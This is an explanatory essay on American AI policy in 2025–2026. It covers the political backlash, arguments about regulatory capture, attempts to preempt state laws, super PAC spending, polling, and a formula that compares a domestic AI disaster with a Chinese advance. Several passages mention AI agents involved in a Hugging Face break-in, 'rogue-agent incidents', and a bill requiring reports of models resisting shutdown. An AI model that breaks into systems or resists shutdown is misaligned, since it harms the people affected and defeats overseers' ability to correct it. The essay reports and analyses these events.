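*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by October 2026, lawmakers and White House officials had come to see AI leaders as a "monumental political liability". Executives who say their products could end civilization or put millions out of work can hardly expect the public to like AI. Sacks said of the reaction, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

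The timing offers some support for this. The share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause and hundreds of scientists and executives compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. But ChatGPT arrived in the same period, so people may have been reacting to the product. Warnings have since become much louder, but the share has hardly changed.

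Many Americans tell pollsters they accept the warnings. Hashim and colleagues cite polls in which 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 60 percent thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. But opposition comes mostly from more ordinary fears. In a Washington Times opinion article, Lilla Nora Kiss of the National Association of Scholars, who thinks the backlash benefits China, traces it largely to fears that AI will destroy jobs and that data centers will burden households, a burden people can see on their electricity bills.

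Executives have contributed to the fear about jobs. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* criticizes Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and cites an estimate that a loss of that size would equal about six weeks of normal labor-market turnover. The prediction has either frightened people needlessly or warned workers of a danger they would have discovered anyway.

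The industry's own campaigners also argued before the midterms that people did not hate AI enough to change their votes, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In a New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centers as their most important issue. If the campaigners are right, warnings about AI have so far done little political damage.

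AI companies would also take a risk by staying silent about the dangers of their models. Cruise lost its permit partly because regulators believed it had withheld facts about an accident. If OpenAI and Anthropic had denied for years that their models were dangerous, the public would probably be less forgiving after a disaster.

### Do safety rules protect the biggest companies?

When Amodei published his November plan, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", the use of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks's argument that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when they sell a single family of models. A startup with many small models would pay these costs repeatedly.

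Andreessen's 2023 essay explains the politics of AI regulation with an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists campaigned to ban Sunday sales of alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from the ban. Andreessen compares people who sincerely worry about AI to the Baptists, and the leading AI companies' executives to the bootleggers.

The GDPR shows that this can happen without anyone planning it. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) found that websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15 percent when the law took effect, and that Google's share of the market grew. By the end of 2018 the websites were using as many suppliers as before.

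Sacks also has a fair point about the threshold in a new bill. The draft, which Anthropic wrote, would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs as a frontier model. The leading models now take about 10²⁷, 100 times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Because computing gets cheaper every year, a fixed threshold would cover smaller and smaller companies.

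But this is an argument for a better threshold. In October Sacks himself wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). California and New York already reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so startups are exempt. Still, a small company could release a dangerous model that anyone can download and alter. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about such models.

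The leading companies haven't behaved like a cartel seeking protection, at least until recently. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI's president has given millions to a campaign against strict rules. Opponents of regulation also have money at stake. Andreessen's firm owns shares in startups that would have to comply. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that executives at Sacks's venture capital firm are among the directors of Innovation Council Action, an advocacy group. Since both sides would profit from winning, their motives are a poor guide to which rules are good.

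### Did regulation ruin nuclear power?

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen blames the loss of nuclear power on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict a technology until someone shows that it is safe. He calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. Regulation did raise the cost of American reactors, but many of the most burdensome rules came after the Three Mile Island accident, and reactor orders had collapsed for economic reasons four years before it.

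If the rules did the damage, that is also a reason to prevent accidents, because the accident made legislators and regulators willing to impose them. Thierer, who condemned the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, agrees with CNAS that sudden government action can slow the industry. They disagree about whether rules written in advance would make such action less likely.

### Overriding the states

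The accelerationist view has shaped federal policy mainly through attempts to preempt state AI laws. Companies complain that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow, and Europe's divided market suggests the worry is reasonable.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Republicans tied the ban to federal money for broadband, and Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version. Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, then abandoned the deal, saying that until Congress passed its own protections, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

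That autumn, supporters failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. It created a task force at the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, and it told the Commerce Department to list burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

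In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that would override state laws that burden AI development, but leave states their powers over child safety, the location of data centers and their own use of AI. The White House also advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. Illinois enacted its law on frontier models in July, and by early December Congress had not passed legislation based on the framework.

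### Campaign money

The industry also tried to elect a friendlier Congress. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among the largest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Anthropic backs its rival, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

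Their largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept.

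That analysis found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future had reported no new donations for the previous quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

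These results don't show that AI money harmed the candidates who took it, because Democrats were winning nearly everywhere. Most of the Republicans Public First supported in close races lost too. But the network was supposed to frighten legislators out of regulating AI, and after the election they had less reason to fear it.

### Does blocking state laws make the backlash worse?

Critics of preemption argue that overriding state laws without replacing them would leave people with nowhere to take complaints about AI. McGuire also warned that resisting regulation builds pressure for harsher rules later. Voters opposed preemption by about three to one in a late 2025 YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that campaigned against it.

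The evidence that preemption has fed the backlash is weaker. Congress has never passed preemption, so nobody has lost a state protection because of it. The most damaging opposition concerns data centers, and both the December order and the March framework let states decide where to build them. New state rules haven't always calmed people either. After California passed two chatbot laws, state attorneys general kept suing OpenAI. The critics' prediction is plausible mainly for the period after a disaster, when voters would ask why Washington had stopped their state from acting.

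A federal law could avoid this by setting either a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or a floor, which is a minimum they may exceed. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a new version of the FRONTIER Act with a federal floor (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). That would protect state laws but leave companies with the patchwork they dislike.

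The 1966 car safety law offers a compromise. It barred states from setting a different standard for any aspect of a car's performance that a federal standard already covered, but let them regulate the rest. An AI law on this model would give accelerationists the single national rulebook they want, but only one subject at a time, because Congress would have to regulate each subject before it could stop states from doing so.

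## Could a domestic disaster cost the United States more than a Chinese advance?

People who call a domestic disaster the greatest threat to American AI are comparing the harm from a disaster with the harm from a Chinese advance, but they rarely estimate either one. Five weeks after CNAS warned of an AI Chernobyl, it published *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* (2025), which describes China winning customers abroad with cheap technology. CNAS's summary does not quantify the resulting US loss. Months of lost lead are a convenient unit for comparing the two dangers.

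### How many months would restrictions cost?

Restrictions shrink the American lead only if they slow the United States more than China:

lost lead = T × (s_US − s_CN)

T is how long the restrictions last, in months. Each s is the share of normal progress a country loses in that time, so a rule that halved the speed of American companies would make s_US 50 percent. The inputs in these three illustrations are invented.

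| Illustration | T | s_US | s_CN | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short halt | 12 days (0.4 months) | 100% | 0% | 0.4 months |
| Long slowdown | 24 months | 50% | 20% | 7.2 months |
| Shared slowdown | 24 months | 50% | 50% | None |

In the short halt, every American company stops for about as long as OpenAI did in September 2026, which would barely reduce a lead of six to eight months. The long slowdown would use up about all of that lead. The shared slowdown holds American companies back as much as the long one, but China loses the same year of progress too.

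A US-China treaty would aim for the shared slowdown. If China signed and then ignored it, the United States would lose 12 months. Amodei warned of this danger in September and wanted strict verification of any agreement, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国*, 2026).

### When is a disaster the greater threat?

The two dangers also differ in how likely they are. A disaster is the greater threat if

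p × T × (s_US − s_CN) > q × G

where p is the chance that a disaster happens and leads to the restrictions, G is the number of months China gains by its own advance, and q is the chance of that advance. Both chances must cover the same period, such as the next three years.

If China has an even chance of gaining three months, its expected gain is 1.5 months. The long slowdown is then the greater threat only if p is above about 21 percent (1.5 ÷ 7.2). The short halt is not the greater threat at any p, because even a certain loss of 0.4 months is smaller than 1.5.

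Small changes in the estimated probabilities can reverse the result. If each of the three steps from disaster to lasting restrictions has a 50 percent chance, p is 12.5 percent and China is the greater threat. If each has a 60 percent chance, p is 21.6 percent and a domestic disaster is the greater threat. Few people could say with confidence which estimate is closer to the truth.

The next table changes one input of the long slowdown at a time.

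| Change | Lead lost (months) | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 21% |
| Restrictions last 6 months | 1.8 | 83% |
| Restrictions last 5 years | 18 | 8% |
| The US loses 30% of its progress | 2.4 | 63% |
| China loses none of its progress | 12 | 13% |
| China loses 40% of its progress | 2.4 | 63% |
| China's own advance would gain 1 month | 7.2 | 7% |
| China's own advance would gain 7 months | 7.2 | 49% |
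| China's own advance is 90% likely | 7.2 | 38% |

The formula is most sensitive to the difference between the two countries' losses. Over two years, changing either country's loss by ten percentage points moves the result by 2.4 months, a third of the total.

### Which inputs have evidence behind them?

The best evidence concerns China's advances, because testers regularly measure how far its models trail American ones. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Beijing company's model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. At hacking, it matched an American model only four months older. The overall gap had apparently narrowed by about two months since April.

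Kimi K3 followed in July. scaling01 estimated that it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks and adjusts for their difficulty. On Artificial Analysis's index, which gives more weight to short coding and agent tasks, the gap was 1.2 to 1.6 months. But by late November, Ahmed was reporting that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

A Chinese gain of three months therefore looks ordinary, but so does losing it by the autumn. If such gains usually reverse, counting one as a lasting three-month loss for the United States exaggerates the Chinese threat. The longer trend is disputed. By extending the trend lines, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never on Epoch AI's.

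Evidence on how long restrictions last is plentiful but varies too widely to settle much. The government lifted its controls on Fable after 18 days, while the American freeze on new reactors lasted decades.

No country has yet put lasting limits on its whole AI industry, so any figure for how much speed the United States would lose is a guess. Drug research offers a rough precedent. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell by about 83 percent in the United States and 67 percent in Britain. The American drug law of 1962 explains only part of the difference of about 17 points, which is a little over half of the 30 points in the long slowdown.

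China's loss depends partly on how much its companies learn from American models. In *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, Seth (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorized distillation. scaling01 found that leading Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, despite having fewer chips. Distillation is one possible reason, and another is that it may be easier to follow a leader than to lead.

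China's loss also depends on whether its own government halts AI development. In a total halt of three months, the length of the 2026 freeze on robotaxi permits, China would lose 12.5 percent of two years' progress, and the American loss in the long slowdown would rise to nine months. In a 19-month halt, like the one on reactor approvals, China would lose 79 percent, and the United States would end up seven months further ahead. The three-month halt is more realistic because Chinese leaders would have strong reasons to keep an AI halt short.

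The type of restriction matters as much as its length. A cap on training would slow American companies directly, but a ban on releasing strong models might hardly slow their internal work, while Chinese companies would lose the models they learn from. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, makes a similar argument that deliberate pacing would probably also slow open models from other countries. China could then slow down more than the United States, and the real American lead would grow, though it might look smaller from outside. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 seemed to catch up because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models.

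Nobody has measured p, the chance of a disaster that leads to lasting restrictions. It could plausibly be above or below 21 percent, so the evidence cannot confirm or refute the claim that a disaster is the *greatest* threat.

### What would precautions cost?

A precaution is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss from a disaster by more than it costs, so officials can judge it without knowing which danger is greater. The blogger Scott Alexander estimates the cost of such precautions in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

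Alexander starts with the cost of the tests for dangerous abilities that companies would run under laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, run similar tests on annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. Alexander estimates that a large company would spend $25 million on testing and at least $25 billion on training a model like GPT-6, so the tests would add at most 0.1 percent to the cost. People at AI companies told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would raise this to about 1 percent. Alexander adds another 1 percent for the next round of demands, outside audits and checks on where chips are.

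Alexander estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China and can train a model ten times as large. If the rules added 2 percent to the cost of training, it could train one 9.8 times as large. Alexander considers a tenfold advantage worth a lead of one to two years. If equal multiples of computing power add equal amounts of time to the lead, the rules would shorten it by about three to six days.

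In the long slowdown, a precaution that took three to six days would, on average, save as much time as it used if it cut p by 1.5 to 3 percentage points. Alexander thinks that panic after even a small AI catastrophe could affect the industry as September 11 affected aviation. He also thinks that rules that halved the chance of such a catastrophe would probably be worth 1 percent of training costs. The muted reaction to the Hugging Face break-in suggests that a small incident is less likely to cause a panic than Alexander supposed.

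The estimate of 1 or 2 percent is probably too low. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* objects that compliance slows a whole organization and can't be treated as a separate expense. Facebook's legal department, for example, has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, but the post argues that it slows the business by far more than 2.5 percent. The post does not measure this effect, and it accepts that the lawyers may prevent enough harm to justify the delay. If rules costing 1 percent of the training budget slowed American companies by 5 percent, the companies would lose 1.2 months of lead over two years. The rules would then have to cut p by about 17 points to make up for the loss.

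Stronger measures are much more burdensome. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that checking the location of chips would require companies to redesign how they sell chips and run data centers. One noted that capping training at the level of the last frontier models, as safety advocates often request, would become a heavier burden every year as companies bought more chips.

Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. If every American company did this twice a year, the country would lose less than a month annually. Amodei's proposed legal wait could delay it by four to six months a year at the very most. No plausible cut in the probability of a domestic disaster would justify that loss on competitive grounds alone, so the case for the legal wait has to rest on the danger of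 the models themselves.

Alexander thinks chip sales matter far more than safety rules. He cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which projected how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would reduce that to ten times, and permitting direct sales of advanced chips to China would reduce it to about two. On Alexander's rough conversion, a fall from a tenfold to a twofold advantage would shorten the American lead by eight to 17 months, more than the long slowdown would. An American decision to permit chip sales is therefore at least one other candidate for the greatest threat.

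### What does the formula leave out?

An AI accident in China could frighten Americans. Chernobyl reduced reactor construction far outside the Soviet Union, and the birth defects caused by thalidomide, nearly all of them abroad, led to a stricter American drug law. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people. The following August, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to the hospital. In 1986 Congress required companies to tell local communities which dangerous chemicals they held. A Chinese AI disaster followed by a minor American one could similarly lead to new American rules.

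An accident in China could also provoke a backlash in the United States, so the risk of a backlash is higher than the chance of a domestic disaster suggests. American precautions can remove only part of that risk, because they would do little to prevent a Chinese accident. China might even recover from such an accident sooner than the United States. If the Chinese government stopped all AI work for three months while American law halved progress for two years, the United States would lose nine months relative to China.

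A Chinese advance can also weaken American restrictions. Within a year of the Soviet Union launching the first satellite in October 1957, the United States had created NASA and begun spending heavily on science education. If a Chinese breakthrough led Congress to lift the long slowdown after one year, the loss would fall from 7.2 months to 3.6. American companies could also regain ground once restrictions ended, since they would have more computing power than the Chinese companies ahead of them. But hurried deregulation would make another disaster more likely.

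The formula measures only the lead in the best models, but a disaster could also slow the spread of AI use. The share of working-age Americans using AI rose by 1.7 percentage points in the second quarter of 2026. Halving that pace for two years would leave the share about seven points lower than if the pace had held. Alexander expects rules on use to do more harm than rules on training, and cites a 2024 Colorado law that would require schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their AI systems for discrimination every year.

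A month of lead may also be worth less than the comparison assumes. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how a marginal advantage in one frontier model becomes military domination, and why models should count for more than factories, energy or alliances. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Thomas Edison's early lead in electricity did not change the balance of power. A lower value for each month would shrink both sides of the inequality in proportion, so the ranking would stay the same, but the lead would matter less compared with the people a disaster harmed.

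The formula leaves out the victims. A disaster that killed 10,000 Americans and slowed both countries equally would count as no loss. Someone who cares about more than the lead would accept a much longer delay to prevent such a disaster than the few days or weeks that the competitive case alone can justify.

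## Has the argument persuaded people whose priority is beating China?

The competitive case for caution is meant for officials, legislators, analysts and voters who care most about the American lead. Several national security specialists have adopted it since 2025. The Trump administration became far more willing to restrict frontier models in 2026, but mainly because of what the models could do. Senior officials still cited China as a reason not to slow down.

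### The analysts who make the argument

Five days before the deadline for public comments on the administration's AI Action Plan, CNAS (2025) warned that dismantling the AI Safety Institute would be a "self-inflicted wound".

Two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations made the slow-backlash version of the argument in early 2026. McGuire had worked on technology policy for President Biden's National Security Council, and Lissner had advised Vice President Harris. In *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*, Lissner (2026) warned that popular anger "could derail America's AI ambitions". Lissner had met more than 300 Americans from 29 states to ask about foreign policy, and found that they wanted to talk about AI. Many accepted that AI made the country stronger but worried more about jobs, schools and electricity bills.

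Lissner and McGuire recommend much the same package of safety rules, help for displaced workers and tight export controls, but Lissner doubts that voters who have lost jobs will care about beating China. If that is right, the competitive argument can persuade officials but will do little to win a candidate votes.

People from AI companies have made related arguments, including Anthropic in 2024 and Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI in 2025.

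Most of these people already favored some AI rules or had worked for Democratic administrations, so they are weak evidence that the argument converts anyone. A convert would be someone who opposed rules because of competition with China and later supported them for fear of a disaster at home. Even McGuire wants to widen the US lead before regulating.

In The Washington Times in June 2026, Lilla Nora Kiss agreed that hostility to AI at home helps China, but concluded that Americans should resist that hostility. Kiss put China three to six months behind the United States and wrote that "U.S. hesitation is a strategic advantage for China". Kiss treats new restrictions as part of the backlash, while CNAS and McGuire think well-made rules would prevent one.

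### What moved the administration

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 included several things CNAS had asked for. It called for CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, including the risk that they could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also called for federal incident-response teams to prepare for AI failures and for the government to update its cybersecurity playbooks. It proposed a center for sharing information about AI security threats instead of the central collection of incident reports that CNAS wanted.

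The plan's stated purpose for incident response was to limit damage to essential services when AI systems fail, not to prevent a backlash. Its first recommendations were about removing regulation. The government had received more than 10,000 comments on the plan, and much of the plan's testing continued work that the AI Safety Institute had begun under Biden, so nobody can credit the passages on incident response and testing to one article.

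The institute survived, but it was renamed CAISI and its mandate included assessing foreign models. That mandate gave China hawks a reason to keep it that was unrelated to disasters at home.

The clearest account of officials changing their minds dates from April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of an earlier Mythos model because of its hacking ability. Political Wire's *America Wakes Up to AI's Dangerous Power* (2026) quotes The Economist's report that the models' rapid progress was "unnerving members of the Trump administration" who had previously worried more about overregulation but now feared a threat to national security. Within about two months, the administration issued Executive Order 14409 and forced the Fable shutdown. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) calls this an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight over frontier AI.

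The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says the administration was "mugged by reality" and created a secret de facto licensing system. The center is a liberal think tank critical of the administration, but its explanation agrees with The Economist's. The center also thinks the summer's rogue-agent incidents made both governments more willing to talk about AI risks.

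The administration had accepted that some models were dangerous, but it did not conclude that caution would help the country compete. It still thought slowing down would help China. On September 8, 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

OpenAI and Anthropic also explain the risks to officials mainly in terms of security. In the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, recorded after the break-in, Sasha Baker of OpenAI said that conversations with the Biden and Trump administrations had been much the same, covering hacking and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic did make a competitive argument, but it was about distillation. Chhabra thought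 the American lead was six to nine months and could be closer to 18 without distillation.

### Moran's bill and CNAS's second article

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026)). That was almost four weeks before OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in, so the break-in can't have prompted the bill.

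The Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to fall under the act. Developers of those models would have to report incidents including models resisting shutdown, theft of model weights, and signs that a model can speed up the development of stronger ones. Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents.

The bill closely resembles what CNAS had proposed, but Moran defended it on other grounds. In his office's announcement, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, he said he wanted AI to flourish, "but not without accountability and not without human oversight". A supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, made the competitive point, saying that the United States leads the world in AI and that the bill "extends that advantage". Beall meant that the bill would give the government information without telling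 companies how to innovate. This is a milder claim than the argument that a disaster would hand the lead to China.

Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) had also proposed incident reporting nine months before the CNAS article, asking Congress for a voluntary national reporting hub in *Message Incoming*. In May 2026, a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed a reporting program inside the Defense Department (*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, 2026). The record supports only the claim that CNAS may have helped make such proposals familiar to Republicans.

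CNAS made a different argument after the break-in. Its *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), by Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan, appeared on July 27, six days after OpenAI's admission. It warns that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it, and it never mentions rivalry with China. The only race it discusses is the one among companies to release new models, which it says could discourage them from spending enough on safety research. Egan had also co-written CNAS's November 2025 paper, which did warn of a panic.

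By July 2026, Scanlon and Egan had less need for the competitive argument because they could describe a real accident, whereas in 2025 CNAS had to persuade readers to care about a hypothetical one. The accident had also not turned the public against AI, so predicting a backlash might have looked weaker than describing what the agents had done. CNAS is still interested in China, as its June report on the threat from Chinese AI shows.

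The article supports Moran's bill and calls for extending Executive Order 14409 to models that companies use only internally. It also calls for more funding for CAISI, which gets about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart. CNAS, the Institute for Progress and the America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials founded, have all asked for increases, to between $59 million and $100 million a year. Evidently, people can support a larger testing agency even if they disagree about the danger of a backlash.

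### What voters choose when China is part of the question

Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, but few put it first. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that about four in ten adults considered American leadership extremely or very important, including 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats. About 36 percent thought China was already more advanced. Chatbot users were more likely than other adults to think the United States was ahead, but only 16 percent of them did. A warning that a disaster could end the American lead may matter little to people who think China is already ahead.

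AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast. The parties gave similar priority to human control of AI but differed on competition with other countries. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly under half of all adults said competing with China should be a high priority, far fewer than said the same of human control.

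Some pollsters have asked people to choose between priorities for AI. TIME reported a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America against rivals such as China. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports voters' opinions during the 2025 fight over state AI laws. The most recent poll, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), surveyed 1,007 likely voters.

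| Source | Cautious option | Support | Faster option | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, 2024 | Use safety restrictions and testing to stop any country building a powerful AI system | 50% | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 23% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | Develop AI as quickly as possible, with fewer rules | 9% |
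| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Protect children and teenagers online | 86% | Generally avoid regulation, for growth and innovation | 7% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Mandatory safety and security standards | 78% | No regulation | 8% |

The cautious option did worst in the one question that named China, but that question also had the most extreme cautious option, so the difference may have little to do with China. Child protection has the widest margin, but few people would choose against protecting children in any poll. So the table can't show which argument persuades best.

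Swartz (2026) reports a more direct test in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and the American lead. A majority chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less supportive than others, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 survey, a majority had also supported keeping the lead and slowing China down.

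These questions treat safety as a trade-off against the US lead, whereas the competitive argument is that safety helps the country compete. The answers show that many voters would accept a smaller lead for the sake of safety, so they don't need that argument. The minority who chose the lead do need it, but nobody asked them whether the risk of a disaster would change their answer.

Voters can also find an argument convincing without acting on it. In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland showed 1,202 adults arguments against requiring AI programs to pass a government test, including the argument that such caution would hurt innovation. Majorities of 59 to 69 percent found the arguments convincing, yet the public remained more wary of unconstrained AI than of regulation.

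One poll result supports the claim that rules can reduce a backlash. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning a local data center and allowing one with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban. That fell to 38 percent when the data center came with safeguards, including protections for workers, which suggests that some opponents are open to compromise. But the question was hypothetical, the institute wants more rules, and residents who object to noise and electricity bills might still vote no.

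### Message tests

The closest thing to a test on conservatives is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, ran groups of conservative and liberal men and women in two rounds in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script to show how they felt about each part.

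The first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second script instead described the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". It gives no sample size, effect size or sponsor. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, which may explain some of the effect.

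Some conservative men hesitated to support rules because they thought nothing would make China restrain itself too. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Conservatives also worried more than liberals that China would get advanced chips, and the script called for stronger export controls. None of the messages Engagious describes claims that an American disaster would put China ahead.

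In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies and showed them quotations without naming the speakers. Thirty-five percent agreed with David Sacks that the country should do everything it can "to help our companies win", and 21 percent disagreed. Forty-four percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man, and 60 percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that its builders must "cultivate moral discernment". The quotations differ in length, tone and subject, and the Pope's is hard to disagree with, so the differences in agreement don't isolate the effect of Sacks's appeal to competition.

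Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment in which each person judged a congressional candidate with a randomly assigned party and position on AI. Candidates of both parties gained support if they wanted AI companies to pay for harm to children. Republican candidates in the most strongly pro-Trump states lost support if they favored preemption. None of the positions concerned China.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random. Across seven countries, respondents on average preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, so Chinese people's greater trust in AI does not mean they want it unregulated.

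None of these tests isolates the argument that a disaster at home would put China ahead. A good test would randomly give people the competitive argument, a plain safety argument or no argument, then ask everyone about the same specific rule. Detecting a five-point difference between two versions would take about 1,600 people in each group. A test that size is feasible with Republican voters but not with senators or White House officials, so evidence about officials has to come from their votes, statements and private accounts.

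### What safety advocates could object to

Critics of the race narrative object that making the argument means accepting that narrative. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence comes "almost entirely" from people associated with the United States. The paper warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed. Someone who repeats the story to win support for safety rules could therefore make the race worse.

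A critique quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the race to AGI is mainly among American companies, and that many who talk of a Chinese threat profit from it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats such talk as a political weapon, citing Senator Ted Cruz's call in 2025 to beat China by innovating, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". If every rule has to help the United States win, the strongest safety measures will fail that test, as Amodei's waiting period does when judged only on competitive grounds.

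Supporters can reply that the president, many legislators and American intelligence agencies already believe that China wants the lead, and that an advocate who first has to talk them out of that belief may never get to discuss safety. China's models are also close behind, whatever its leaders intend. This is a good reply for modest rules such as incident reporting, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a pause.

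Brundage and Werner (2025) made a different argument to the same audience in *America First Meets Safety First*. They expected China to build very powerful AI eventually, whatever the United States did, so they wanted Washington to compete while negotiating safety measures that each side could verify. They thought this was plausible because President Trump likes making deals. The conservative men who wanted a binding agreement might prefer this argument to the warning about a disaster, but Bessent's remark in September 2026 suggests that it had not convinced the administration either.

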